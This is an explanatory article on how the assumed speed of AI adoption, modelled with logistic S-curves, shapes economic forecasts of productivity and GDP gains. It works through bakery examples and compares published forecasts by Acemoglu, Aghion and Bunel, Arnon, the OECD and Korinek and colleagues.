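# How assumed diffusion speed drives forecasts of AI's economic and social effects

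## Exposure, adoption and the S-curve

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes output, wages and jobs only to the extent that firms and workers use it, and new technologies usually take years to spread. Economists call this spread diffusion and have studied it since the 1950s, first on American farms and later in factories, offices and homes. A forecast of AI's economic effects by 2035, for example, therefore rests on an estimate of what the technology can do and an assumption about how much of that will be in use by then. Two forecasters who agree about AI's abilities can still publish very different numbers because they assume different diffusion speeds.

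### What AI could do, what pays, and what is in use

Exposure is the share of work tasks that a technology could in principle perform or speed up. It doesn't measure when people will start using the technology for those tasks. For example, bakers check their ingredients for spoilage. A camera and an image-recognition system could do this, so the task is exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. American occupational data imply that checking food quality makes up roughly 6 percent of a baker's duties.

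Other occupations are much more exposed. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon estimates that 75.5 percent of tasks in office and administrative work are exposed to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), compared with 14.4 percent in production work, the category that includes bakers. These figures depend on Arnon's cut-off, which counts a task as exposed if AI could do at least half of it. By that measure, 40 percent of US labour income is exposed. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 framework Arnon follows, used the same task ratings but got about half that share, largely because he left out tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent.

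Automating an exposed task does not always save money. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000. If checking ingredients accounts for 6 percent of their pay, or $14,400 a year, a vision system that fully replaced those checks would have to cost less than that each year, including the camera, training on pictures of bad flour and upkeep. The cost-effective share is the part of exposed work that passes this kind of test at given prices. In the research behind the example, vision tasks accounted for less than 2 percent of US non-farm pay, and those that firms would find attractive to automate accounted for 0.4 percent of that pay. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* presents the same gap in another form. Automation is technically feasible for 80 percent of vision tasks, but only 23 percent, weighted by pay,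 are both feasible and cheaper to automate. Most of the difference comes from the cost of fitting a general system to one firm's work.

The cost-effective share depends on prices and on who pays for development. If a vendor sold one ingredient checker to a thousand such bakeries, it would pay for development once, against $14.4 million in yearly wages. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this for 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. When each firm builds its own system, about 11 percent of the pay for vision-exposed work is worth automating, and the share rises sharply when a single service covers the whole economy. The model also lets firms automate part of a task. Because accuracy gets steeply more expensive near perfection, a bakery might do best with a cheap system that passes the obvious cases and leaves the doubtful sacks to a baker.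 The 11 percent figure is therefore not strictly comparable with the 23 percent figure, though both concern only computer vision. Arnon applies the 23 percent figure to generative AI, even though it was estimated for computer vision.

Adoption is actual use, and a statement about adoption needs a date and a unit. Even if a machine could check the bakery's flour and save it money, the bakery might go on checking by eye for another ten years. The owner may not have heard of the system, may distrust it, or may expect a better one next spring. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond AI Exposure*, the source of the bakery example, that exposure measures cannot predict the pace of automation because they capture only overall potential. Their own cost test narrows that potential considerably, but it cannot predict when the owner will act either.

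### Why adoption tends to follow an S-curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. This shape begins with each potential user's decision, which Hall (2004) stressed in *Innovation and Diffusion* is a choice between adopting now and adopting later. Most of the cost, in equipment and learning, comes at the start and cannot be recovered, while the benefits arrive gradually and are uncertain. Waiting therefore has value, and most potential users wait.

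In one family of models, bakers stop waiting once they learn from other bakers that the system works. New adoption is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slow again once few non-users remain, so it peaks in between. Economists call these epidemic models because an infection spreads in the same way.

Another family, which economists call probit models, can produce an S-curve even if every user knows about the technology, because users gain different amounts from it. The five-baker shop could gain $14,400 a year, while a plant with fifty bakers on the same pay could gain $144,000. If the yearly cost of a system falls steadily from $200,000 towards nothing, the few very large plants adopt first, the many mid-sized ones follow close together, and the smallest come last. If the gains across users form a bell-shaped distribution, the share that has adopted follows an S-curve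 as the cost falls.

Costs need not fall on their own. Hall notes that a new technology often has only a small advantage when it first appears, and that it improves as early users find its faults and suppliers adapt it to new settings. The old technology can improve too, which slows adoption of the new one. Sailing ships, for example, became much more productive in the nineteenth century under competition from steam.

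In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and explained the differences in speed and final level partly by how much farmers stood to gain. Edwin Mansfield extended the approach to industrial firms in 1961, and later summarized the finding in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that an innovation's spread depends on its profitability and the size of the investment it requires. The sociologist Everett Rogers described in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) how early users become models for their less expert peers.

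A price cut does a lot where cost holds users back and rather little where nobody has heard of the product, so it helps forecasters to know which mechanism is at work. The S-curve alone can't show which it is, because both mechanisms produce one. According to *Innovation diffusion in heterogeneous populations*, the pattern of acceleration differs enough between mechanisms to tell them apart in principle, and adoption follows an S-shape "frequently, though not invariably". Hall's exceptions are fads, and business practices that cost little to try and little to drop. A monthly AI subscription looks more like those than like a new factory, so a curve that can only rise may suit it less well.

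### The logistic formula

The usual mathematical version of the S-curve is the logistic function. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, a study of AI and displaced workers, writes it as

a(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − a₀)/a₀) · e^(−κt))

Here a(t) is adoption after t years as a fraction of its final level, a₀ is adoption at year zero, and κ (kappa) sets how quickly adoption rises. The formula follows from assuming that adoption grows at the rate κ · a · (1 − a). As in an epidemic, new adoption is proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users. Growth is fastest at the halfway mark, where it equals κ/4 of the final level per year.

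That final level is the ceiling. Because a(t) runs from 0 to 1, adoption in the economy is a(t) times the ceiling. Levy Yeyati assumes that firms will eventually automate 35 percent of labour tasks, so a(t) = 0.5 means they have automated 17.5 percent.

Speed is easier to grasp as a number of years. The 10-to-90 time is how long adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, and it follows from the formula in a few steps. Divide the adopted fraction by the fraction still to come. Under the logistic, this ratio a/(1 − a) grows by the factor e^(κt) over t years. At 10 percent adoption the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold. Setting e^(κT) = 81 gives

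T = ln(81)/κ ≈ 4.39/κ

Levy Yeyati's two cases, a κ of 0.30 and a κ of 1, therefore take 14.6 and 4.4 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used the slightly narrower span from 12 to 88 percent, which takes almost exactly 4/κ years. The table starts both of Levy Yeyati's cases at 10 percent of the ceiling.

| Years from start | Adoption at κ = 0.30 (% of ceiling) | Adoption at κ = 1 (% of ceiling) |
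|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 | 45 |
| 5 | 33 | 94 |
| 10 | 69 | almost 100 |
| 15 | 91 | almost 100 |

The two curves start at the same level and are nearly equal after fifteen years, but in year five one is almost three times as high as the other. A forecast for that year therefore differs by the same factor depending on which curve is used.

An error in the assumed starting level of adoption can shift a forecast by years. At κ = 0.30, adoption takes eight years to climb from 1 percent of the ceiling to 10 percent. A forecaster who puts today's adoption at 10 percent when it is really 1 percent therefore places the entire curve eight years too early, even if the assumed speed is correct.

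The ceiling is the hardest of these numbers to know early, because in the first years a logistic curve looks almost the same whatever level it will flatten at. The ceiling can also change. Griliches expected the ceilings for hybrid corn to shift as better seed came along, although a constant ceiling fitted the data well in all but the marginal areas. The problem is probably worse for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread to most kinds of industry, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

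The formula also leaves out prices, profits and quality. Looking back on the corn research, Griliches described the logistic as a curve in which time is "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises because years pass. Economic factors can affect the forecast only through the choice of κ and the ceiling. One way to check these choices is a hindcast, which runs the forecasting method on past data and compares the result with what happened.

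### Share of what?

An adoption percentage means little without its unit. In a hypothetical town with ten bakeries and a hundred bakers, one large plant employs 55 bakers and nine small shops employ five each. Only the plant buys the ingredient checker, and 30 of its bakers use it for half of their checks. Adoption could then be correctly reported as 10 percent of firms, 30 percent of workers or 15 percent of the hours bakers spend checking ingredients. Because checking takes up 6 percent of their working hours, it could also be reported as 0.9 percent of all hours worked.

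Their paths over time also differ. Griliches reported that almost no Iowa farmer planted all of the farm's corn with hybrid seed on the first try, and that most began with a small fraction. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore well above the share of land planted with them. The gap reflects intensity of use, or how much each adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that traditional measures count a company as an adopter even if only one worker has the technology.

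Intensity of use can also change the shape of the curve. According to Comin and Mestieri, the logistic fits well when researchers count adopters. But in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found that the technologies they studied did not follow a logistic curve when they included intensity. One likely reason is that the share of people using a technology cannot exceed 100 percent, while use per person has no such limit. Card payments per person, for example, can keep rising long after everyone has a card.

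Arnon compares generative AI with earlier workplace technologies using different units of adoption: the share of workers who use a computer, the share of employment in firms that report using cloud services and, for smartphones, the industries in which at least 2 percent of job advertisements mention them. The forecast itself requires the share of profitably automatable tasks that AI already performs. In the town of bakers, using the share of workers instead of the share of checking hours would double the estimate.

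### Levels and growth

Most long-run forecasts express AI's effect through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery bakes 3 percent more bread with the same bakers, ovens and building, its TFP has risen 3 percent.

That gain is a level effect, a lasting rise in the amount produced. The bakery stays 3 percent ahead of where it would have been, but it does not pull further ahead each year. A growth effect raises the yearly growth rate, and it compounds for as long as it lasts. The two are easy to confuse during a transition, because an economy moving to a higher level grows faster while it moves. Suppose full adoption of some technology raises an economy's TFP by 3 percent and the gain arrives in step with adoption. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling then raises TFP by 2.4 percent. This adds about 0.16 percentage points to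 annual growth if it takes 14.6 years, and about 0.55 points if it takes 4.4 years. The economy ends up at the same level in both cases, and the extra growth stops once adoption levels off.

Converting between annual growth gains and level gains takes some care with dates. Levy Yeyati converts an annual gain of 0.4 percent, sustained for ten years, into a level gain of 4.07 percent. Arnon's projection includes both a level effect and a permanent growth effect. AI's yearly contribution to TFP growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades as adoption saturates, leaving a permanent addition of a little under 0.04 points. The permanent addition arises because the industries most exposed to AI already have faster productivity growth, and they come to make up more of the economy.

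## How an adoption curve becomes a growth forecast

Many forecasts of AI's effect on productivity come from multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP exposed × share of that adopted × labour cost saving × labour share of cost

Economists call this a task-based calculation because it starts from the tasks that workers do. It works for a single bakery as well as for a country. Suppose the shop with five bakers has total costs of $480,000 a year, half of which is pay. Checking ingredients takes up 6 percent of pay, and the shop hands all of the checks to a vision system that costs a third less than the bakers' time. Multiplying the 6 percent task share by 100 percent adoption, the one-third saving and the one-half labour share gives 1 percent of total costs. In dollars, the checks used to cost $14,400 and now cost $9,600, a saving of $4,800. The formula includes the labour share because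 AI saves only on pay here, while flour, ovens and rent cost the same as before.

Acemoglu (2025) applied the rule to a whole economy in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of the framework that Arnon follows. Other forecasters have kept the rule and changed the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows three such sets of inputs side by side and lets readers enter their own.

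The second factor can leave out the speed of adoption. Acemoglu uses the share of affected work that is cost-effective to automate, so his ten-year figure is right only if firms automate all of that work within ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, instead uses the share of affected work that firms actually do with AI at a given date.

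Forecasters who multiply the share of exposed work that is profitable to automate by an adoption rate have to measure adoption as a share of that profitable work. Suppose a quarter of exposed work is profitable to automate, and firms already use AI for a tenth of exposed work. The adoption rate is then 40 percent, and multiplying it by the quarter correctly gives 10 percent of exposed work. Multiplying the quarter by the tenth would give only 2.5 percent. Arnon avoids this error by measuring adoption only against the tasks that firms can profitably automate.

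### Why four numbers can be enough

Cheaper flour checks affect more than the bakery. Restaurants pay less for bread, a baker moves to another job, and a camera maker hires. Forecasters can avoid tracing all these effects by using a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that under perfect competition, where no producer can influence prices, a small percentage change in one industry's efficiency changes GDP by that percentage times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If oil sales equal 2 percent of GDP and oil producers become 1 percent less efficient, GDP falls by 0.02 percent.

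The theorem holds because, in such an economy, a resource is worth the same in every use. An hour that a baker no longer spends on flour is worth an hour's pay, whether the baker then shapes loaves or leaves to drive a van. The economy therefore gains the cost the bakery saved. Moving resources around further adds nothing, because one buyer's gain would equal another's loss.

The TFP gain also doesn't depend on whether AI replaces the baker or helps the baker work faster, although that difference matters a great deal for pay. Korinek and colleagues show that the gain depends only on how much the cost of the task falls.

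### Where the calculation goes wrong

The theorem is exact only for small changes, because it weights each change by a spending share from before the change, and large changes move those shares. Baqaee's example is oil, whose sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980 as supply shrank. A supply cut of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares the US electricity industry with Walmart, which has about the same sales. Losing electricity would plainly do more damage than losing Walmart, and a setback in electricity production would do more harm than an equal improvement would do good.

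*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the rule to a much larger change. Its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks found that each year of progress in leading AI models cut the time a task takes by 8 percent. Projecting this trend over the coming decade gives an average productivity boost of about 175 percent. The paper uses that boost in place of the labour cost saving and gets productivity growth of about 20 percent in ten years. But a cost saving cannot exceed 100 percent, and a worker who gets 175 percent more done per hour needs 64 percent less time per task. With 64 percent in the formula and the other inputs unchanged, growth falls to about 7 percent. Neither figure is exact for a change this large. For small changes the two measures are nearly equal, since 5 percent more output per hour is 4.8 percent less time per task.

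Korinek and colleagues compare the shortcut with an exact solution. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it for 40 percent of that work, and it raises output per hour by 57 percent (0.45 in logarithms) where they use it. With labour earning 60 percent of income, the shortcut gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a TFP gain of about 3 percent. The exact gain is 0.029, so the error is small at this scale.

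The shortcut overstates large gains mainly because of bottlenecks. Flour checks make up only 3 percent of the bakery's costs, so even making them free could not cut costs by more than 3 percent. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, the remaining tasks take up more of total spending and limit what further progress can add. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these remaining tasks weak links. In their model, firms cannot easily substitute one task for another, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

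Baqaee and Farhi (2019) estimated in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that slow-growing bottleneck sectors, whose share of sales rose over time, reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

Some omissions instead make the forecast too low. The rule counts only savings on existing tasks, so it misses new products and new kinds of work. Arnon lists both, along with changes in quality, among the limits of the Penn Wharton forecast. Evidence from Belgian manufacturers suggests how much such things can matter. Baqaee reports that when 1 percent of a firm's suppliers were new, its unit costs fell by about 0.3 percent, whereas under perfect competition they would not have changed. Gaining and losing suppliers could account for around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018.

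AI could also speed up the research behind later technologies. Korinek and colleagues include this effect and find that it adds little by 2030. In their model, research spending is a share of GDP, so a 5 percent gain in GDP raises research by 5 percent, and TFP growth rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. But the model leaves out any feedback from research to better AI, and they regard the result as a likely lower bound.

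Jones and Tonetti model a loop in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. When they base the model on the past record of US private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Even this explosion takes more than three decades, so in these models a ten-year forecast depends far more on adoption than on the research loop. Stronger feedback from AI to AI research than either model includes could change that.

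### Adding the years

The four factors give a long-run gain with no date attached. Arnon brings in time by multiplying it by an adoption rate for each year:

TFP gain in year t = long-run gain × a(t)

Suppose half of GDP is exposed, firms eventually adopt AI for half of that, AI saves 40 percent of labour costs on the work it is used for, and labour is half of total cost. The long-run gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent. The ceiling for a(t) is 100 percent because the second factor already excludes work that firms will never do with AI. Let adoption start at 5 percent of that ceiling and follow a logistic curve.

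With a κ of 0.30, the ratio of non-adopted to adopted work starts at 0.95/0.05 = 19. Over ten years it is multiplied by e^(−3), or 0.0498, which brings it down to 0.946. Adoption in year ten is therefore 1/1.946, or 51.4 percent. Because 5 percent was already adopted at the start, the decade adds 5 × (0.514 − 0.05) = 2.3 percent to TFP. The table repeats the calculation for half and double that speed.

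| | κ = 0.15 | κ = 0.30 | κ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-to-90 time (years) | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| Adoption after 10 years (% of ceiling) | 19 | 51 | 96 |
| TFP gain added after 5 years (%) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2.32 |
| After 10 years (%) | 0.70 | 2.32 | 4.53 |
| After 20 years (%) | 2.32 | 4.53 | 4.75 |
| After 40 years (%) | 4.53 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Peak yearly contribution (percentage points) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
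| Years until the peak | 20 | 10 | 5 |

All three economies end up 4.75 percent above where they started. But the fastest has gained about nine times as much as the slowest after five years, and more than six times as much after ten. The same numbers recur along the diagonals because the curve depends only on κ multiplied by t, so doubling the speed halves the time it takes to reach each stage.

AI's contribution to TFP growth in any year is the long-run gain times that year's rise in adoption. It therefore peaks when adoption is halfway to its ceiling and rising by κ/4 a year, which gives

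peak yearly contribution = long-run gain × κ/4

For a 5 percent long-run gain and a κ of 0.30, the peak addition to annual growth is 5 × 0.30/4, or about 0.38 percentage points. Since the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/κ, the peak is about 1.1 times the long-run gain divided by the 10-to-90 time. Readers can use this to check published forecasts. For example, a 5 percent gain that takes 29 years to go from 10 to 90 percent cannot add half a point to growth in any year.

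The effect of an error in speed depends on where the forecast date falls on the curve. Raising κ by a tenth adds 0.37 percentage points to the ten-year gain in the middle case, where year ten falls on the steepest part, but only 0.12 points in the slow case and 0.10 in the fast one.

Raising the long-run gain by a tenth instead adds 0.07 points in the slow case, 0.23 in the middle case and 0.45 in the fast case. In the slow and middle cases, then, a forecaster with limited time should spend it on estimating the speed of adoption. The size of the gain matters more only if diffusion is nearly finished by the forecast date. That is unlikely within five years at any of these speeds, so a five-year forecast depends mostly on the assumed speed.

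Forecasters often turn a cumulative gain into an average yearly rate, which hides the shape of the adoption curve. The MIT Stone Center divides the logarithm of the gain by the number of years, and notes that the resulting rate does not apply beyond that period. In the fast case, the gain averages 0.44 points a year over the first decade. Extending that rate through the second decade would predict another 4.5 percent, when only about 0.2 percent remains. In the slow case, extending the first decade's rate would underestimate the second decade's gain, because the average rises from 0.07 points a year to 0.16.

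A GDP forecast must also account for the investment that higher productivity attracts. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, TFP in 2030 is 3.1 percent higher than it would be without AI, while GDP is 8.3 percent higher. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, which adds roughly 5.5 points to GDP because capital earns about 40 percent of income in their model. With the same adoption curve, the GDP gain ranges from 6.4 to 10 percent depending on how readily investors supply the capital.

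### When the potential gain also grows

A long-run gain fixed at 5 percent is a simplification, because better models expose more tasks to AI and lower prices make more of them worth automating. Arnon lets the share of GDP that AI will eventually affect grow from just under 10 percent to around 15 percent over two decades, and the labour cost saving rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Together these changes make the long-run gain about 2.4 times as large.

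Korinek and colleagues use one logistic curve for the share of tasks that AI affects and another for the share of that work done with it. In their middle scenario, the share of tasks affected rises from 14 to 30 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, and the share of that work done with AI rises from 10 to 40 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all work done with AI, which rises from 1.4 to 12 percent, more than eightfold. Diffusion alone would raise it fourfold.

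They choose the 2030 values and work backwards to the speeds. For diffusion, adoption rises from 10 to 40 percent in three and a half years. The ratio of adopted to non-adopted work therefore rises sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3, so κ is ln(6)/3.5, or about 0.51. At that speed, adoption takes just under nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and a reader who finds that too short has to dispute the 40 percent chosen for 2030.

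In the worked example with a κ of 0.30, if the long-run gain rises steadily from 5 to 10 percent over twenty years, the ten-year gain is 3.6 percent instead of 2.3. The peak contribution is about 0.71 points a year instead of 0.38, and it comes one to two years later. The simple peak rule no longer holds because growth now comes both from firms adopting AI and from firms already using it that find more uses for it.

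The second source continues after adoption has levelled off. With a κ of 0.60, AI still adds about 0.26 points to growth in year fifteen, whereas with a fixed potential it would add less than 0.01. This addition lasts only as long as the potential keeps rising, even though it looks like a growth effect.

Applying a single adoption rate to all exposed work also treats tasks that AI has only just learned to do as if firms had been using AI for them for years. Suppose that new models double the long-run gain from 5 to 10 percent in year five, when adoption at a κ of 0.30 has reached 19 percent. The calculation then raises TFP by almost 1 percent immediately, and the ten-year gain is 4.9 percent. If firms instead start the new tasks at 5 percent adoption and follow the same S-curve, the ten-year gain is 3.3 percent.

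Real cases probably fall between the two. A bakery that already pays for an AI service to write its orders could use an improved version for staff rotas within a week. But it still couldn't use a camera to check its flour until the owner bought one and trained it on pictures of bad flour.

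## What productivity forecasts assume about speed

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity over the next ten years differ by a factor of ten or more, and some of the furthest apart use the same four-factor formula. Five forecasts cover most of the range. Acemoglu's and Arnon's are near the bottom. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used their own numbers in Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), modelled slow, medium and fast adoption in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. Korinek and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2030, and their extreme one is far above the other forecasts.

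The last column of the table changes only the adoption assumption. Its figures are rough calculations from the published inputs, not the forecasters' own results.

| Forecast | Adoption assumed | Published gain | Gain with other adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% of exposed tasks within ten years | TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.9% if the share is 30% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 50% of exposed tasks within ten years | TFP up 6.8% in ten years | 3.1% if the share is 23% |
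| Arnon | 23% of exposed tasks eventually, at the pace of earlier office technologies | TFP up 1.5% by 2035 | About 0.6% at half the speed |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 30 to 60% of US firms by 2034 | US labour productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | About 0.65 to 1.3 points if AI's capability stays the same |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 60% of affected work by 2030 | TFP up 13.4% by 2030 | About 4% if the share is 20% |

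### The same formula with two adoption shares

Acemoglu estimates a ten-year productivity gain of 0.66 percent by multiplying exposure, adoption, labour cost saving and labour share (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066). The 23 percent adoption rate comes from the cost study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. Raising it to 30 percent gives a gain of 0.87 percent. Even if firms automated every exposed task within the decade, the gain would be only 2.9 percent, less than half of Aghion and Bunel's figure, so most of the difference between the two forecasts must come from something other than adoption.

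Aghion and Bunel's version is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. They object that fixing the adopted share at 23 percent assumes AI will get no cheaper to install for ten years. They estimate that if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, about half of exposed work will be worth automating by the end of the decade, and they consider anything from 23 to 80 percent plausible. Varying only this share across that range gives 0.31 to 1.09 points of extra TFP growth a year, around a central estimate of 0.68. Their range for exposure gives 0.21 to 0.78 points and their range for cost savings gives 0.46 to 0.68, so the adopted share affects their forecast most.

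The tenfold gap between the two forecasts has a different make-up. Each forecast is the product of four inputs, so the gap is the product of the four input ratios. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, and each input's share of the sum shows how much of the gap it accounts for. The inputs and ratios come from the MIT Stone Center.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
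|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those tasks adopted | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |

Adoption accounts for a third of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's, and exposure for almost half. Studies that rate jobs task by task put the exposed share near 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel instead use a study that starts from the abilities each job requires, which gives about 60 percent for the United States. They assume that exposed tasks' share of GDP equals their share of all tasks. The difference in cost savings comes from one trial, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster. Aghion and Bunel included the trial, but Acemoglu left it out because the programming task was so narrow.

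Even the third due to adoption isn't purely a matter of speed. Aghion and Bunel, like Acemoglu, don't account for the years a firm might take to act, so the factor of 2.2 reflects a disagreement about how much work will be worth automating by the mid-2030s.

The logistic curve can be used to add a delay to these forecasts. If adoption starts at 5 percent of its ceiling, the economy gets 46 percent of the long-run gain after ten years at a κ of 0.30, and 91 percent at a κ of 0.60. Acemoglu's gain would fall from 0.66 percent to 0.3 or 0.6 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 percent to 3.2 or 6.2 percent. Because a common delay shrinks both forecasts in the same proportion, Aghion and Bunel's would still be about ten times Acemoglu's.

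Aghion and Bunel also try a method without a task formula, and its result depends heavily on the assumed timing. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8 percent a year between 1899 and 1913 and by 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, as factories reorganized around electricity. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the spread of digital technology in the late 1990s. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it repeated the electricity wave, or 0.8 if it repeated the digital one.

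To date the wave, they note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and they count AI's lag from the 1990s, when systems that learn from data began to replace hand-written rules. That puts the gains in the 2020s and 2030s. Arnon's adoption comparison counts from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A thirty-year lag from then would move the wave to the early 2050s, and a forecast for the next decade would include almost none of it.

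### Forecasts with an explicit path

Arnon is the only one of the five to publish a single dated path over several decades. Arnon bases it on the adoption of earlier workplace technologies, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using ten years after the first mass-market product. Adoption then grew more slowly. In this forecast, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

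Arnon's sensitivity test counts more tasks as exposed, which raises the 2075 gain from 3.7 to 4.4 percent. The yearly figures also allow a rough test of speed. Adding them up, with straight lines between the published years, gives a gain of about 0.6 percent by 2030. If everything from 2025 onwards took twice as long, the gain would not reach 0.6 percent until 2035, compared with 1.5 percent in Arnon's forecast for that year. If it all happened twice as fast, the 2035 gain would be about 2.5 percent.

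These two figures somewhat overstate the effect of diffusion speed, because they also reflect faster or slower improvement in AI itself. Still, halving the speed removes more than half of the 2035 gain, whereas the wider definition of exposure adds roughly a fifth to the 2075 gain. At half speed, the economy would have about three quarters of the published gain by 2075.

The OECD economists started with the United States. *Miracle or Myth* (2024) combined the productivity gains measured in experiments with the share of activity exposed to AI and the pace at which firms would adopt it. Its main estimates were 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity, which is output per unit of labour and so also includes the effect of added investment.

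The 2025 forecast by Filippucci and colleagues covers all seven G7 economies and re-estimates adoption. They start from the share of firms that now use AI regularly in their core business and project its growth along three S-curves. The slow path is based on the spread of electricity, the medium path on computers and the internet, and the fast path on mobile phones. In their forecast, 30 to about 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany use AI in this way by 2034, compared with 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. They assume that AI raises productivity by 30 percent on the tasks it affects, which is the average of the three most precise experimental estimates.

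The estimates for the G7 are 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year with slow adoption, 0.5 to 1.0 with medium adoption and 0.8 to 1.3 with fast adoption. Across these scenarios, the United States and Britain gain 0.4 to 1.3 points. Italy and Japan gain 0.2 to 0.8, partly because their adoption is lower and they have less finance, software and professional work.

The range from 0.4 to 1.3 reflects differences in what AI can do as well as in how fast it is adopted. The slow scenario assumes the abilities of 2023 language models alone. The medium and fast scenarios add software that developers could build around those models, which raises the exposed share of tasks from about 50 to about 80 percent in the most exposed industries. Filippucci and colleagues don't pair slow adoption with the wider abilities, or fast adoption with the narrower ones.

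The published numbers allow a rough separation of the effects of speed and capability. For the United States, adoption in 2034 is twice as high on the fast path as on the slow one, and the contribution to growth is 3.25 times as high. If the contribution is proportional to adoption, speed accounts for a factor of 2 and capability for a factor of about 1.6, the same as the ratio of 80 to 50 percent. Changing speed alone would then raise the contribution from roughly 0.65 to 1.3 percentage points with the wider abilities, and from 0.4 to 0.8 with the narrower ones. Speed probably matters a little more than this, because some firms already use AI, so the increase in adoption from today's level is more than twice as large on the fast path.

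None of these scenarios includes improvements in the models after 2023, so the effect of fast adoption could exceed the upper figure.

Forecasts also differ in how they convert the share of firms using AI into the share of work done with it. Filippucci and colleagues treat a firm that uses AI in its core business as using it for all of its exposed tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead set the starting share of affected work done with AI at 10 percent, although 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, because firms that use it do so for few tasks and only some of the time. The same proportional discount would cut the OECD's 60 percent to about 33 percent. That is probably too large a discount, because the OECD's stricter definition of use already excludes firms whose staff only occasionally draft an email with AI.

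### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, which they call substantial, has a modest and an extreme counterpart that start from the same mid-2026 readings.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| κ implied by the rise from 10% | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
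| 10-to-90 time (years) | 19 | 9 | 6 |
| Extra output per hour where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to 2030, more than three times the growth in the fastest year of the 1990s boom. Part of this growth comes from diffusion three times as wide as in the modest scenario. The shortcut formula gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144 for the extreme scenario, where 0.80 is the productivity gain in logarithms. Replacing the diffusion share of 0.60 with the modest scenario's 0.20 gives 0.048. The same change lowers the result of the exact equation, which allows for bottlenecks, from 13.4 percent to about 4 percent.

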